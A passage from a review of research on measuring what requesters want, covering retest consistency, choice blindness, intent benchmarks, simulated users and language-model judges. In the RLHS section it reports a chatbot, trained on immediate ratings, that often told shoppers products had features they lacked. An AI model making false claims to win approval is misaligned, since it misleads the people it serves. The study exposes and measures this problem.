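In Voorhees's experiment, the overlap between a topic's author and an outsider was below 0.5, but the overlap between an assessor's two judgments of a duplicate is 0.81 to 0.85. These figures come from different documents, and an assessor may remember the first copy, which would raise the second figure. Even so, requesters' own inconsistency seems to account for only part of their disagreement with outsiders.

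Contradictory pairs were further apart in the judging order than consistent ones in all five sets of documents, and the difference was statistically significant in three. In the 1997 set, TREC-6, assessors judged an average of 133 documents between the two copies in a contradictory pair and 32 between those in a consistent pair. They were more consistent if they had seen similar documents in between. Scholer and colleagues suggest that assessors either forgot their criteria or changed them. Forgetting seems to fit slightly better, because seeing similar documents should help less if an assessor has really changed their mind. Assessors were also more likely to call the second copy relevant if they had just called another document relevant, which probably has nothing to do with the topic.

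*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closer to requesters' own needs because its participants compared answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. After three days, they repeated only 68% of their preferences. They repeated 34 of 46 preferences (74%) when they had first called an answer much better, but only 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it slightly better. Switching to "about the same" also counted as a change, so not every change was a reversal. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded the slight preferences when training and testing its models. That makes sense if the aim is less noisy data, but in many of those cases the participant may never have had a definite preference.

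People may be more consistent when they describe responses than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two model responses on a five-point scale, then re-rated some pairs after a substantial delay with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. These rates of 67% to 79% compare well with the 68% for preferences, since repeating an exact rating is harder than choosing the same side again, but 24 cases are too few to conclude much more.

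Pooling people's judgments makes them more stable but doesn't help to identify what one person wanted. In *Testing the stability of "wisdom of crowds" judgments of search results* (2016), Zhitomirsky-Geffet, Bar-Ilan and Levene had 87 people judge the results of two queries, then judge them again two months later. The combined judgments changed much less than the individual ones. This is reassuring for comparing search engines, but a combined judgment can stay the same even when everyone has changed. That would happen if half the people who type a query switched from wanting a fix to wanting an explanation and the other half switched the opposite way.

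A later judgment isn't necessarily worse than an earlier one. In *Categorical relevance judgment* (Zhitomirsky-Geffet, Bar-Ilan and Levene, 2018), people sorted 20 search results into groups by relevance three times, a month apart. Their judgments were closest to the search engine's ranking in the third round, which the researchers attribute to opinions stabilising. Participants may have needed to see the results a few times before forming a firm view. But the researchers supplied the results, and people with a pressing need of their own might form one sooner.

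### Ratings before and after the consequences are known

People can also change their rating of a reply without changing their goal. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 people in an imaginary online shop. Each person received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about products whose features they could not see. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

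Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback. It often claimed that products had features they lacked. These participants' average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 after they learned the outcome, and the regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the product, was 64%. The other half used a chatbot trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. Their average rating barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, and the regret rate was 23%.

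The researchers had set the requirement, so what participants were looking for did not change. Someone who saw only the first group's two ratings might think participants had changed their minds about what they wanted, when they had only learned that the product was wrong. Similarly, the programmer might withdraw her approval of a confident explanation after learning that it was wrong, even though she wanted to know the cause both times.

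It therefore seems sensible to ask requesters about their goal early and about the result late. The later ratings in Liang and colleagues' study were better informed, but they would not help determine whether someone had wanted an 8K television. The participants had no money at stake and learned the outcome immediately. In real use, the consequences of an answer may take months to appear, and by then the requester may have forgotten the original request.

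### Whether people know what they wanted

Psychologists have questioned whether people can report accurately on their own minds even when asked immediately. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and instead explain their judgments with theories about plausible causes, which an observer could often supply too.

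Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion was controversial. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that their review was selective and that their own data do not support the conclusion once demand characteristics (cues that tell participants how the experimenter expects them to respond) are taken into account. It also objects to their use of the similarity between participants' and observers' explanations as evidence, since both groups might give the same explanation because it is right. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were about as inaccurate as the participants' reports.

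Even if Nisbett and Wilson are right, their argument is mainly about causes. They accept that people know their own plans better than an observer does, and that a person may know whether they were pursuing a particular intention when an observer does not. The programmer could be right about her goal when she says "I wanted to find out what had changed" and still be wrong about the cause of her preference when she says "I preferred the first answer because it was clearer." Their criticism is a good reason to distrust studies that infer intent from people's explanations of their preferences, but a much weaker reason to distrust a requester who says what she was trying to do, provided she had decided what she wanted and the researcher asks soon enough.

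Choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has replaced their choice, is a more direct challenge. In the original experiments, Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose between photographs of faces and secretly swapped some of the choices. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and often gave confident reasons for choices they had not made.

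Wu repeated the experiment with responses from language models. Fifty people compared pairs of responses and explained their choices. On four trials each, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants reported only 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. They were then shown the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

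The experiment with swapped responses is strong evidence that people will defend a choice they didn't make, but weaker evidence that they had no preference. Participants saw the swapped response alone, so to notice the swap they had to remember the wording of a text they had just read and had no personal use for. Some of their explanations matched the original response, which suggests that they remembered more than they reported. Others may have noticed something odd and assumed that the page was right. People also notice more when they care about the subject. Wu cites detection rates of 33% to 50% in earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes.

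None of these experiments swapped a person's own goal for a different one. The programmer might well object if a researcher told her she had asked for a fix when she had wanted an explanation, but nobody has tested this. Until someone does, researchers should avoid asking requesters to approve a ready-made description of their intent, as in Bodonhelyi's study, where participants accepted or corrected a model's label. It is safer to have requesters write their own description before they see anyone else's.

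### The ceiling on a model's score

If requesters sometimes misreport their intent, a model that always guesses the true intent will still lose points. A retest can be used to estimate how many. Suppose each request has one of two equally likely intents and the true one stays fixed. Each report is right with probability p, and errors on the two occasions are independent. A requester gives the same label twice when both reports are right or both are wrong, so the rate of self-agreement, r, is:

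r = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and assuming that reports are right more often than not, gives:

p = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

If requesters repeat their label 80% of the time, the probability that a label matches their true intent is p = (1 + √0.6) / 2, or about 0.89. A model that always identified the true intent would score about 89%. A model that identified it 90% of the time would score about 81%, because it would lose points when the requester misreports and gain a few when its mistake matches the requester's.

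The same formula gives a rough ceiling for predicting preferences. The 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies a ceiling of 80%, and the 74% for strong preferences implies about 85%. The paper's reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, compared with 59.6% for a language model asked to judge directly. The reward model is therefore about 12 points below the estimated ceiling, compared with 27 points below 100%, though a ceiling based on 46 repeated choices could easily be off by several points.

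The calculation changes if the goal itself can move. Suppose researchers collect one label before the reply and another after it, and a share m of requesters switch from one intent to the other in between. Self-agreement is then:

r = (1 + (1 − 2m)(2p − 1)²) / 2

If 10% of goals switch and self-agreement is still 80%, p rises to about 0.93, because reporting errors explain less of the disagreement. The table shows the score of a guesser who always knows what the requester meant when writing, with self-agreement at 80% in every row.

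| Why accounts differ | Score against labels from before the reply | Score against labels from after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting errors only | 89% | 89% |
| 10% of goals changed, the rest is reporting error | 93% | 85% |
| 20% of goals changed, no reporting errors | 100% | 80% |
| 40% of requesters had no definite goal and answered at random | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, 60% of requesters have a goal and always report it correctly. The other 40% have no goal and repeat their answer half the time by chance, which brings total self-agreement to 80%. The guesser is marked right for half of this second group, although none of them had a true intent. Retesting requesters before they see the reply would help to identify this case, because those whose goals change only on seeing the reply would still repeat their answer.

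All these ceilings could be too high if people repeat the same mistake. Someone who misunderstands "transactional" may misuse it both times, as the T-Online searchers who gave implausible answers might have done if they had been asked again. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent. If all requesters give the same answer twice, the formula gives a ceiling of 100%, even if a tenth of them ticked the wrong box both times and someone who guessed every intent correctly would score only 90%.

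## Studies that fix the intended goal in advance

A researcher can avoid relying on a requester's memory by choosing the goal before the request exists. For example, an experimenter can write "find out what changed since yesterday" on a card and ask someone to get help with it. The goal on the card stays the same, whereas the programmer's account of her pasted error might change within a week. A goal that the experimenter fixes in advance, and therefore already knows, is called a set intent.

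Researchers build such tests in three main ways. They can take a complete request, delete part of it, and check whether the model recovers the deleted part. They can give a participant, or a language model playing the user, a hidden goal to reveal only when asked. They can also start with a goal, work out what someone pursuing it would do, and have the model infer the goal from those actions. Many studies combine these methods.

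### Deleting details from complete requests

VagueBench, the benchmark in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, combines deletion with a simulated user. The researchers began with about 100,000 queries that people had sent to a commercial AI assistant. They removed 48.7% for unsuitable length or unsafe content, 39.3% because they were greetings, test messages or queries that made sense only in context, and 6.1% because they had too little detail to be worth degrading. After a few annotation failures, 4,930 queries remained.

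Two runs of the language model GLM-5 then listed the intent units and detail units in each query, and GPT-5.4 resolved differences between the two lists. An intent unit is a task-level goal, such as summarising an article. A detail unit is a constraint on how to do the task, stored as a name and a value, such as "format: five bullet points". The average query had 1.36 intent units and 4.63 detail units.

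The researchers made two vaguer versions of each query. One original query asked for a summary of an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. The intent-vague version, which removed only the intent, was "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications". The fully vague version also removed details, leaving "Help me work on this article". The hidden information consists of the units in the original list that are missing from the new version. On average, the intent-vague versions kept 77.0% of the units and the fully vague versions kept 18.7%.

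Another model played the user. In one example, the user's goal was to find a Japanese restaurant in Palo Alto for a business dinner, at about $120 per person and ideally with a private room, but the opening message was only "Palo Alto Japanese food". The simulated user volunteered nothing further, but revealed the budget if the assistant asked about price. It answered questions that matched no hidden unit with replies such as "I haven't decided yet".

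None of the seven tested models asked a question on more than 10.8% of the vague queries. The researchers then trained one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, to ask. On intent-vague queries, its rate of asking rose from 1.6% to 88.4%, and its answers' coverage of the original information, measured by F1, rose from 0.49 to 0.64. But coverage rose just as much on complete queries, from 0.58 to 0.74, where nothing was hidden and the trained model seldom asked. Much of the gain on intent-vague queries may therefore come from following stated details more closely. On fully vague queries, coverage rose more, from 0.38 to 0.67, so asking probably helped there.

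To check the labels, two graduate students independently listed the units in 50 complete queries. Their κ was 0.87 with each other, and 0.83 and 0.81 with GLM-5. The paper describes κ as covering every unit that at least one of the three had listed. If so, two of them could agree that a unit was absent only when the third alone had listed it, and at least one of the three κ values could not exceed 0.5. Since all three do, the calculation presumably also included candidate units that nobody had listed, which would have raised the agreement if they were easy to reject.

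The students checked the request stated in the complete query, not what its author wanted. If the programmer had typed "Fix this error in my function" out of habit while hoping to learn what had changed, the students and the model would still have recorded a request for a fix, and that would have become the benchmark's ground truth.

The students also judged whether 100 of the vague queries needed a clarifying question, and said yes for at least 96% of the intent-vague ones and all of the fully vague ones. But they saw each vague query next to the complete one. Anyone who has just read that the diner wants a private room will notice that "Palo Alto Japanese food" doesn't mention it. The models saw only the vague version, so the gap between how often they asked a question and how often the students thought one was needed is probably exaggerated.

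The filtering also limits what VagueBench can represent. It would probably have removed a query containing only a Python error for having too little detail. The benchmark's vague queries are therefore edited versions of unusually complete ones, and people who write complete queries may differ from those who don't.

Other benchmarks apply deletion to AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering. *AM-Bench* (2026) removes the goal, the context or the constraints from a complete task and leaves the rest as unchanged as possible. Its instructions for removing a goal also cover leftover clues, such as a tool that would return the deleted requirements. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varies how clearly an instruction states its intent across 69 families of server-operations tasks but keeps the correct action the same, so a program can check whether the agent changed the wrong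 target or did more than it should have. This makes scoring more objective, but only for goals whose results a program can inspect.

### Recovering a goal from behaviour

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, started with goals and generated the behaviour of someone pursuing them. They used 500 planning problems of the kind found in planning competitions, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, each with two to six goals. They made two copies of each problem, one for a "human" and one for a "robot", and removed one to five goals from the robot's copy. They also added two to four facts to the human's starting situation, so the human had mistaken beliefs about the world.

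A planning program computed the shortest sequence of actions that would achieve the human's goals if the human's beliefs were true. A language model received this plan, the rules, both starting situations and the robot's remaining goals, and had to name the human's goals. An answer counted as correct only if it included every goal and nothing else.

None of the models asked a question when told only to identify the goals. In a second experiment, the researchers told them to ask questions, and another model that knew the goals answered on the human's behalf. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers, averaged over the five problem types, for the two models with full results in both experiments. The researchers used two wordings of the instruction.

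| Model | Wording | Without questions | After questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | A | 18.0% | 24.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | B | 11.6% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | A | 29.2% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | B | 23.0% | 23.6% |

Questions helped Gemma but not Qwen. One reason may be that Qwen more often added goals the human didn't have. With wording A, it did this in 11% of its answers before questions and 36% after. Some runs did not finish, so the percentages before and after questions cover slightly different sets of problems.

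The simulated human was also unreliable. It often listed every goal, which left little to infer, and sometimes wrongly said there were no other goals. Fixing the goal in advance gives the experimenter a known correct answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the simulated human will convey that answer accurately.

The behaviour also does not always contain enough information to identify the goal. When a truck delivers a package to a depot, the truck ends up at the depot, and the plan may not show whether that was a goal too. A model could output goals that fit the plan perfectly and still be marked wrong. People face the same difficulty with real behaviour, but they can use their knowledge of what others usually want, which helps much less when nobody had a reason to want the blocks stacked.

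### Testing consistency without a correct answer

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, avoid the need for a correct answer altogether. By their definition, a model understands intent if it meets two conditions. Prompts with the same intent must produce the same distribution of responses (consistency), and prompts with different intents must produce different distributions (sensitivity). In practice, they measure how far a model meets these conditions by splitting the variation in its responses into three parts:

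Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)]

Here v is the response, expressed as a number, I is the intent, and p is the exact prompt. The first term is variation due to changes in intent, the second is variation due to wording when the intent is fixed, and the third is variation across repeated answers to the same prompt. Dividing each term by the total variation gives three shares that add up to 1. A model that understands intent should have a large first share and a second share close to zero.

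The researchers had GPT-4.1 generate 24 estimation questions in each of five areas, including transport and personal finance. Each question had 12 possible intents. For example, one question asked how many bicycles cross a main bridge per hour, and its intents differed by time of day or week. The same model then translated each question through two other languages and back into English, and the researchers kept ten wordings that differed as much as possible. They asked five Llama and Gemma models for 25 responses each to every combination of intent and wording, and collected about 1.77 million responses in total.

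Intent accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in the two smallest models' responses and about 50% in the three larger ones'. On the bicycle question, 93% of the variation in the smallest model's estimates remained even with the prompt held fixed. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. When asked how many hours a month a city department spends coordinating events, one of them mostly answered around 40 for some wordings and gave many answers above 100 for others. Wording accounted for 69% of the variation on that question.

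A model can pass this test and be wrong every time. Suppose it answers every request for a fix with an explanation and every request for an explanation with a fix. Its responses change with the intent but not the wording, so it meets both conditions perfectly. Similarly, if a model multiplied all its estimates by ten, the three shares would stay the same. Kunievsky and Evans accept this because they want to separate understanding a question from knowing its answer. A model trained only on data from 2020 could understand a question about 2023 and still give an outdated figure. They present their measure as a complement to accuracy and show how to apply the same calculation to correctness scores, but scoring correctness again requires a correct answer.

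The test also needs someone to decide which prompts share an intent. Two people checked 200 pairs of original and reworded prompts. One judged the intent to be the same in 95% of the pairs and the other in 91%, but their agreement beyond chance was low (κ of about 0.16). Kunievsky and Evans attribute the low κ to how rarely the annotators chose "different intent", which is largely right. But of the 25 pairs that at least one annotator rejected, both rejected only three, so it is unclear which rewordings changed the meaning. A model that responded to a real but subtle change in meaning would be penalized for being sensitive to wording.

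In this study, "intent" mostly means the quantity explicitly requested in the prompt. The programmer did not write that she wanted to know what had changed, and paraphrasing the error ten times would not add that information. A consistent model would answer all ten paraphrases the same way, whether or not it had guessed her purpose.

### Simulated users and real users

Fixing the goal in advance gives a study a correct answer to score against, but the person or model given that goal may not behave like a real requester. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight from New York to Seattle, to 451 people and to 31 language models simulating users. They scored the models from 0 to 100 on how closely their behaviour, results and ratings matched people's. The best model scored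 76.0, compared with 92.7 when different groups of people were scored against one another.

Simulated users were more cooperative than people, gave more information at the start and showed less uncertainty. The researchers found that this made the customer-service agent look more successful than it was with people. Part of the gap in scores reflects style, however. Among the 16 simulators in the main results, the best score for communication style was 60.8, compared with 87.4 between people. The gap was smaller for how users shared information, which matters more for recognising intent. The best score there was 88.9, compared with 97.9 between people.

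The people in this study were also pretending to be the customer, based on written instructions. The comparison therefore shows how models and people differ when both are given an intent, but not how either group differs from customers who actually need to change a flight.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), Liu, Yun and colleagues compared simulated users with people who had brought their own requests. They selected 1,000 real chatbot conversations on 16 subjects, had a model summarise the user's main task in each, and gave that task to seven simulated users. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that relied on prompting alone averaged between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users also revealed more about their supposed lives and gave much more positive feedback.

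The seventh simulator, UserLM, had been trained on real users' messages. It wrote only 90 words per conversation, but the kinds of request it made were closest to real users'. That may be partly because some of the test conversations came from the same public collection as its training data. The model-written summaries could also have made all the simulators look less realistic, because a summary such as "create a resume for an accounts assistant" gives the simulated user a clear goal that the original user may have reached only after several messages.

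### Assigned and self-chosen tasks

Search researchers had found a similar difference among people nearly twenty years earlier. Russell and Grimes (2007), in *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks*, had 401 people search from their usual computers, mostly at home. The researchers assigned some tasks, such as finding the address of the nearest branch of a grocery chain. For others, participants wrote a short description of something they wanted to find, then searched for it. Russell and Grimes compared 399 self-chosen sessions with 1,188 assigned ones.

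| | Self-chosen | Assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 287 seconds | 154 seconds |
| Median time | 182 seconds | 97 seconds |
| Different queries per session | 1.36 | 1.83 |
| Uses of the back button | 3.08 | 1.5 |

People spent almost twice as long on their own tasks as on assigned ones, but entered fewer queries. They returned to the same page of results more often and spent more time browsing. Their descriptions of their own tasks were much looser than the assigned tasks. A typical one was "find a leather jacket", whereas one assigned task was to find a man's watch, as a gift, for less than $200.

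Russell and Grimes suggest that people may have been working out what would satisfy them as they searched. They also think people cared more about their own tasks, which could explain the longer sessions without any change in the goal. The assigned tasks covered local businesses, products and images, while the self-chosen ones could be about anything, so subject matter may explain some of the difference. But self-chosen sessions were longer on average than every type of assigned session in the comparison. Participants also had to think of a topic on demand and write down their goal, so searches they began spontaneously might have differed even more.

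An assigned task also gives the user words to search with and a clear point at which to stop. Someone looking for a watch under $200 knows when they have found one, but someone who wants "a leather jacket" may not know whether they want it lined until they see one that is. A model that does well on assigned tasks can identify a goal the user was given, but it may do less well with a user who was not given one.

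### Details the requester has not decided

When researchers delete a detail from a complete request, they know that an answer exists and that the simulated user has it. Real requesters may leave out a detail because they forgot it, thought it was obvious, or haven't decided. In VagueBench, the simulated user says "I haven't decided yet" only when a question matches nothing on its hidden list. A model trained on such conversations learns that this reply means it asked the wrong question. But asking a real diner about budget could be a good question even if the diner has none in mind. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* acknowledges that real preferences may emerge or change during a conversation, and that the benchmark keeps them fixed to make its results reproducible.

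Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, tested how often people can state their preferences. They asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. Participants could answer, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. All of them needed help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75% where they had asked for an explanation. However, any written preference counted, and some people may have answered just because the researchers had asked again.

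The researchers then built a shopping benchmark in which simulated users can't answer certain questions until the assistant has shown them examples or explained the feature. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led users to the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all their preferences from the start, but 27.6% of the time after five turns of conversation. Part of the drop arose because the simulated user had to choose from the final list and might not recognise the right item.

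This is more realistic than assuming that people can answer every question, but the simulated user still discovers a preference that the researchers chose beforehand. The target sweater stays the same whatever happens in the conversation, while a real shopper who sees different examples might end up wanting a different one. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its simulated users begin with broad aims and discover more specific ones, but the researchers derive those aims from a finished piece of work. *AcCoRD* (2026) includes flexible preferences and fallbacks for when the first choice is unavailable, but these are also written in advance.

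For the pasted error, a deletion test might start with a message that includes the request "Explain why this function returns nothing today" and delete everything except the error message. The correct answer would then always be "wants an explanation", though many people who send only an error message may not have chosen between an explanation and a fix. A more realistic test could collect messages that were short to begin with and ask their writers, before they see a reply, which of the missing details they had already decided. The model would have to infer those details and could get credit for offering a choice on the rest.

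## Studies that use language models as judges

Even if a study had the programmer's own note, "find out what changed", someone would still have to decide whether it means the same thing as a model's guess, "wants to know why the function returns nothing". When there are thousands of requests, researchers usually leave this to a model judge, a language model that labels intent or scores another model's response.

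A judge may only have to compare a guess with an answer someone else supplied, such as the programmer's note. Or it may have to decide from the error message alone what she wanted or which reply she would prefer. Studies call both tasks judging, but judges seem to be much better at comparing.

### How researchers build and check a judge

A researcher starts by writing a prompt that describes the task and a scale. For the pasted error, the researcher might include the message and a chatbot's reply, and ask the judge for a 2 if the reply does what the user wanted, a 1 if it partly does and a 0 if it doesn't. The researcher then runs the judge on a sample that people have also labelled and calculates the agreement, usually as κ. If agreement is poor, the researcher rewords the prompt and tries again. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a system for interpreting what users ask of a search and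 recommendation service, points out that such a check applies only to the complete setup tested, including the model version, prompt, scale and threshold, so a new model needs a new check even if the prompt stays the same.

*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) gives an example of this tuning. Its judge, GPT-5.4, had a false positive rate of 43% at first. Adding a sentence that asked for conservative judgments raised its κ with the majority of human annotators from 0.40 to 0.48. Expert annotators had an average κ of 0.72 with each other, and the study treats that as the most a judge could reach, but this ceiling is too low. By the square-root rule from the search studies, a judge that captured everything the experts shared would reach about √0.724, or 0.85, with a single expert, and more with a majority vote.

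Agreement tends to be higher when the judge is given the correct answer. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) had models predict what edit a user would ask for next and compared each prediction with the user's actual request, so the original requester supplied the ground truth for intent. The judge decided whether the predicted request would have produced the same edit. A person who checked 100 of these decisions without seeing the judge's answers agreed with 93 of them (κ = 0.86). That person was an outsider, but comparing two written requests takes much less insight into the user than predicting the next one. Some predictions counted as wrong might still have led to edits the user would have welcomed.

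*iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone according to its owner's preferences, reports a κ of 0.89 between its judge and human annotators on whether the agent met written criteria. This agreement shows that the judge can apply the criteria, but it doesn't show whether the criteria describe what the phone's owner wants. Only one person annotated each of the 100 sampled runs, so the check also can't show how often two people would have agreed.

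*Omni Demand Understanding* (2026) tests whether models can infer users' intent from sound and video, using reference answers that were reconstructed from the media and verified by people. The researchers used three models as judges to see whether the choice of judge affected the ranking of the tested systems. Even if the ranking never changed, that would not show whether the reference answers matched what the users wanted.

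Agreement is usually lower when the judge has to supply the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) had people compare final answers from two versions of an assistant that can ask questions. They called 39 of 96 pairs equally good, and the judge's ranking matched their preference in 41 of the other 57 (72%). Asking a judge to state the intent itself is riskier still, since the AIMS researchers found that models often fail to identify it.

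The people in these checks are usually outside annotators because of cost and access, as in other studies. A high κ then shows that the judge can replace an outside annotator. If outside annotators tend to read a bare error message as a request for a fix, a judge that reads it the same way will pass the check.

### Judges that matched annotators better than annotators matched each other

*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) tested whether an assistant does better when it adapts to the user's personality. Language models played users booking hotels and restaurants, each with an assigned trait such as "disagreeable". The assistant either had no information about the trait, had to adapt to cues in the conversation, or received the trait in its prompt. Two judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, then compared pairs of conversations and chose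 the assistant that the user would probably have found more satisfying.

To check the judges, the researchers recruited people online to compare 175 of the pairs, with two annotators for each. The judges matched the annotators in 59.0% of ratings (κ = 0.34), while the annotators matched each other in 47.4% (κ = 0.19). Part of the disagreement was about ties. Annotators answered "about the same" in 22% of ratings, but GPT-5-mini did so for 7.4% of pairs and Gemma 4 for 0.6%. With ties left out, agreement rose to 76.3% between judges and annotators and to 65.1% between annotators.

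A judge can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other just by always giving the most popular answer, so this result doesn't show that the judges understood the users better than the annotators did. By the formula for requesters' self-agreement, two annotators who agree 65.1% of the time each choose the more popular assistant about 77.5% of the time, and a judge that always chose it would match them just as often. If some pairs are easier than others, the best possible score is lower. The two judges scored 76.3%, so they were about as good as any judge could be at predicting annotators' choices.

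Nobody in the study had the need being judged, because the annotators were outsiders and the users were models acting out a trait and a booking task assigned by the researchers. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues acknowledge this and call their measure "presumed satisfaction". The results for disagreeable users show why this matters. When the assistant was told that a user was disagreeable, two of the three models tended to reply with hostility, and the judges preferred the assistant that had not been told, by 68% to 32%. Most people would probably expect a rude customer to dislike rudeness in return, but only a real customer could confirm that.

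### Bing's use of searchers' own labels

The best case for model judges comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which checked the model's labels against labels from people who had the information need themselves. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) describes how Bing chose a prompt for GPT-4, then one of the most capable models available. Like the earlier study of gold, silver and bronze judges, it reserves "gold" for labels from the person who had the need.

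Bing collected most of these labels from employees and contractors during their normal searching, and others from members of the public. Searchers could see the whole results page and marked results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time of the search. Each query came with a description of the need, details such as location and date, and at least two marked results. The researchers used these results to form about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher had preferred one result to the other, covering about ten languages and fifty countries. They measured the accuracy of a labeller, whether a person or a model, by how often it scored the preferred result higher.

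| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative throughput | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the best prompt | +28% | 10 | 1/20 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 1/100 | 8 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 1/15 | 5 |
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | 1 | 1 |

The employees were mainly scientists and engineers who worked on measuring search quality, so the model beat people who knew the subject well. Bing had used language models alongside expert labellers for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. Retraining parts of its ranking system on the model's labels produced about six months' worth of improvement at once. Trained assessors relabelled a sample every week. Their level of disagreement with the model rarely changed much, and when it did, Microsoft's staff sided with the model as often as with the assessors.

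The paper gives accuracy only relative to crowd workers, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the data are private. Thomas and colleagues say that their labels would be less accurate for queries sampled from a running system, which come without descriptions of the searcher's need. If the human labellers had less information than the model, some of the model's lead came from that difference. Because the searchers were judging results, the study shows that a model can predict which page a searcher will prefer, which is related to naming their intent but easier. A model could learn that people who type "photosynthesis" like pages with diagrams without working out that one of them wanted an image.

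Thomas and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 3,000 documents from a public TREC collection, where the people who wrote the topics had judged the documents. Across 32 combinations of five optional prompt features, κ ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Asking for separate scores for topic and trustworthiness before the overall score raised κ by an average of 0.21. Asking the model to imagine several judges lowered it by 0.13.

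The researchers then took the prompt with the highest κ and paraphrased its instructions 42 times without changing the task. Average κ ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and it is hard to tell from the wording why some paraphrases did better than others. Still, choosing the best paraphrase was fairly safe, because the one chosen using a random half of the documents beat the original prompt on the other half in 989 of 1,000 trials.

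If wording matters this much, it also matters whose labels a team uses to choose between prompts. Bing used searchers' labels, so it favoured prompts that predicted what searchers liked. A team that uses outside annotators' labels will favour prompts that reproduce the annotators' readings, including any mistakes they share. Choosing among 42 paraphrases this way could make a judge noticeably worse at recognising what requesters wanted while its reported agreement goes up.

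In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) repeated the public test with openly available models. All but two matched or beat GPT-4's κ of 0.64, and the best reached 0.80.

### Giving the judge a written account of the need

Keller and colleagues mainly studied how models judge relevance when given only a query. Four models judged passages for two sets of real Bing queries, from TREC's 2019 and 2020 tests. They called 71% and 63% of the passages relevant, compared with 44% and 32% for TREC's human assessors. An earlier comparison, *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), also found that a model often gave higher relevance ratings than NIST's assessors, partly because it made inferences that a person would consider unwarranted.

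The researchers then had a model expand each query into a description of what the searcher had in mind and a list of what would make a passage relevant. With this information, the judges called 60% and 51% of the passages relevant. Their agreement with each other also rose, from a Fleiss' κ of 0.39 to 0.43 on the 2019 queries and from 0.43 to 0.49 on the 2020 queries. However, judges that all read the same description should agree more even if the description is wrong. If a model wrote "the user wants working code" beneath the programmer's error message, four judges could all reject the explanation she wanted.

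Robust04, an older TREC collection, allows a more useful comparison because the people who wrote its original descriptions also judged the documents. The table shows the agreement between those people and one judge, gpt-oss-120b, on a three-point scale.

| Description given to the judge | κ |
|---|---|
| Written by the topic's author | 0.56 |
| Written by a model from the query alone | 0.31 |
| Written by a model from the query and example documents, both relevant and irrelevant | up to 0.44 |

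The example documents came with the assessors' own labels, so they conveyed some of the author's judgment. Even one relevant and one irrelevant document raised κ to 0.42. Another judge, Qwen3-Next, reached 0.56 with such examples, close to the 0.60 it reached with the author's description. A few labels from the requester therefore seem to provide much of the benefit of a full written description.

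In Bing's tests on the same collection, adding the author's list of criteria raised κ by only 0.06 on average, and adding the short description raised it by 0.01. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the effect may be smaller because GPT-4 already had information about public topics such as the Hubble telescope. A model's general knowledge would not include the fact that the programmer's function had worked yesterday. The studies also made different comparisons. Bing's tests compared prompts with and without the author's account, while Keller's judges received a model's guess in its place, and a wrong guess could be worse than none.

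### Soboroff's objection

Soboroff (2024), of NIST, argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that a language model should not make the relevance judgments used to test search systems. He observes that a search system and a judge do the same job, since both predict which documents are relevant. If a model were the better judge, a company could use it as the search system.

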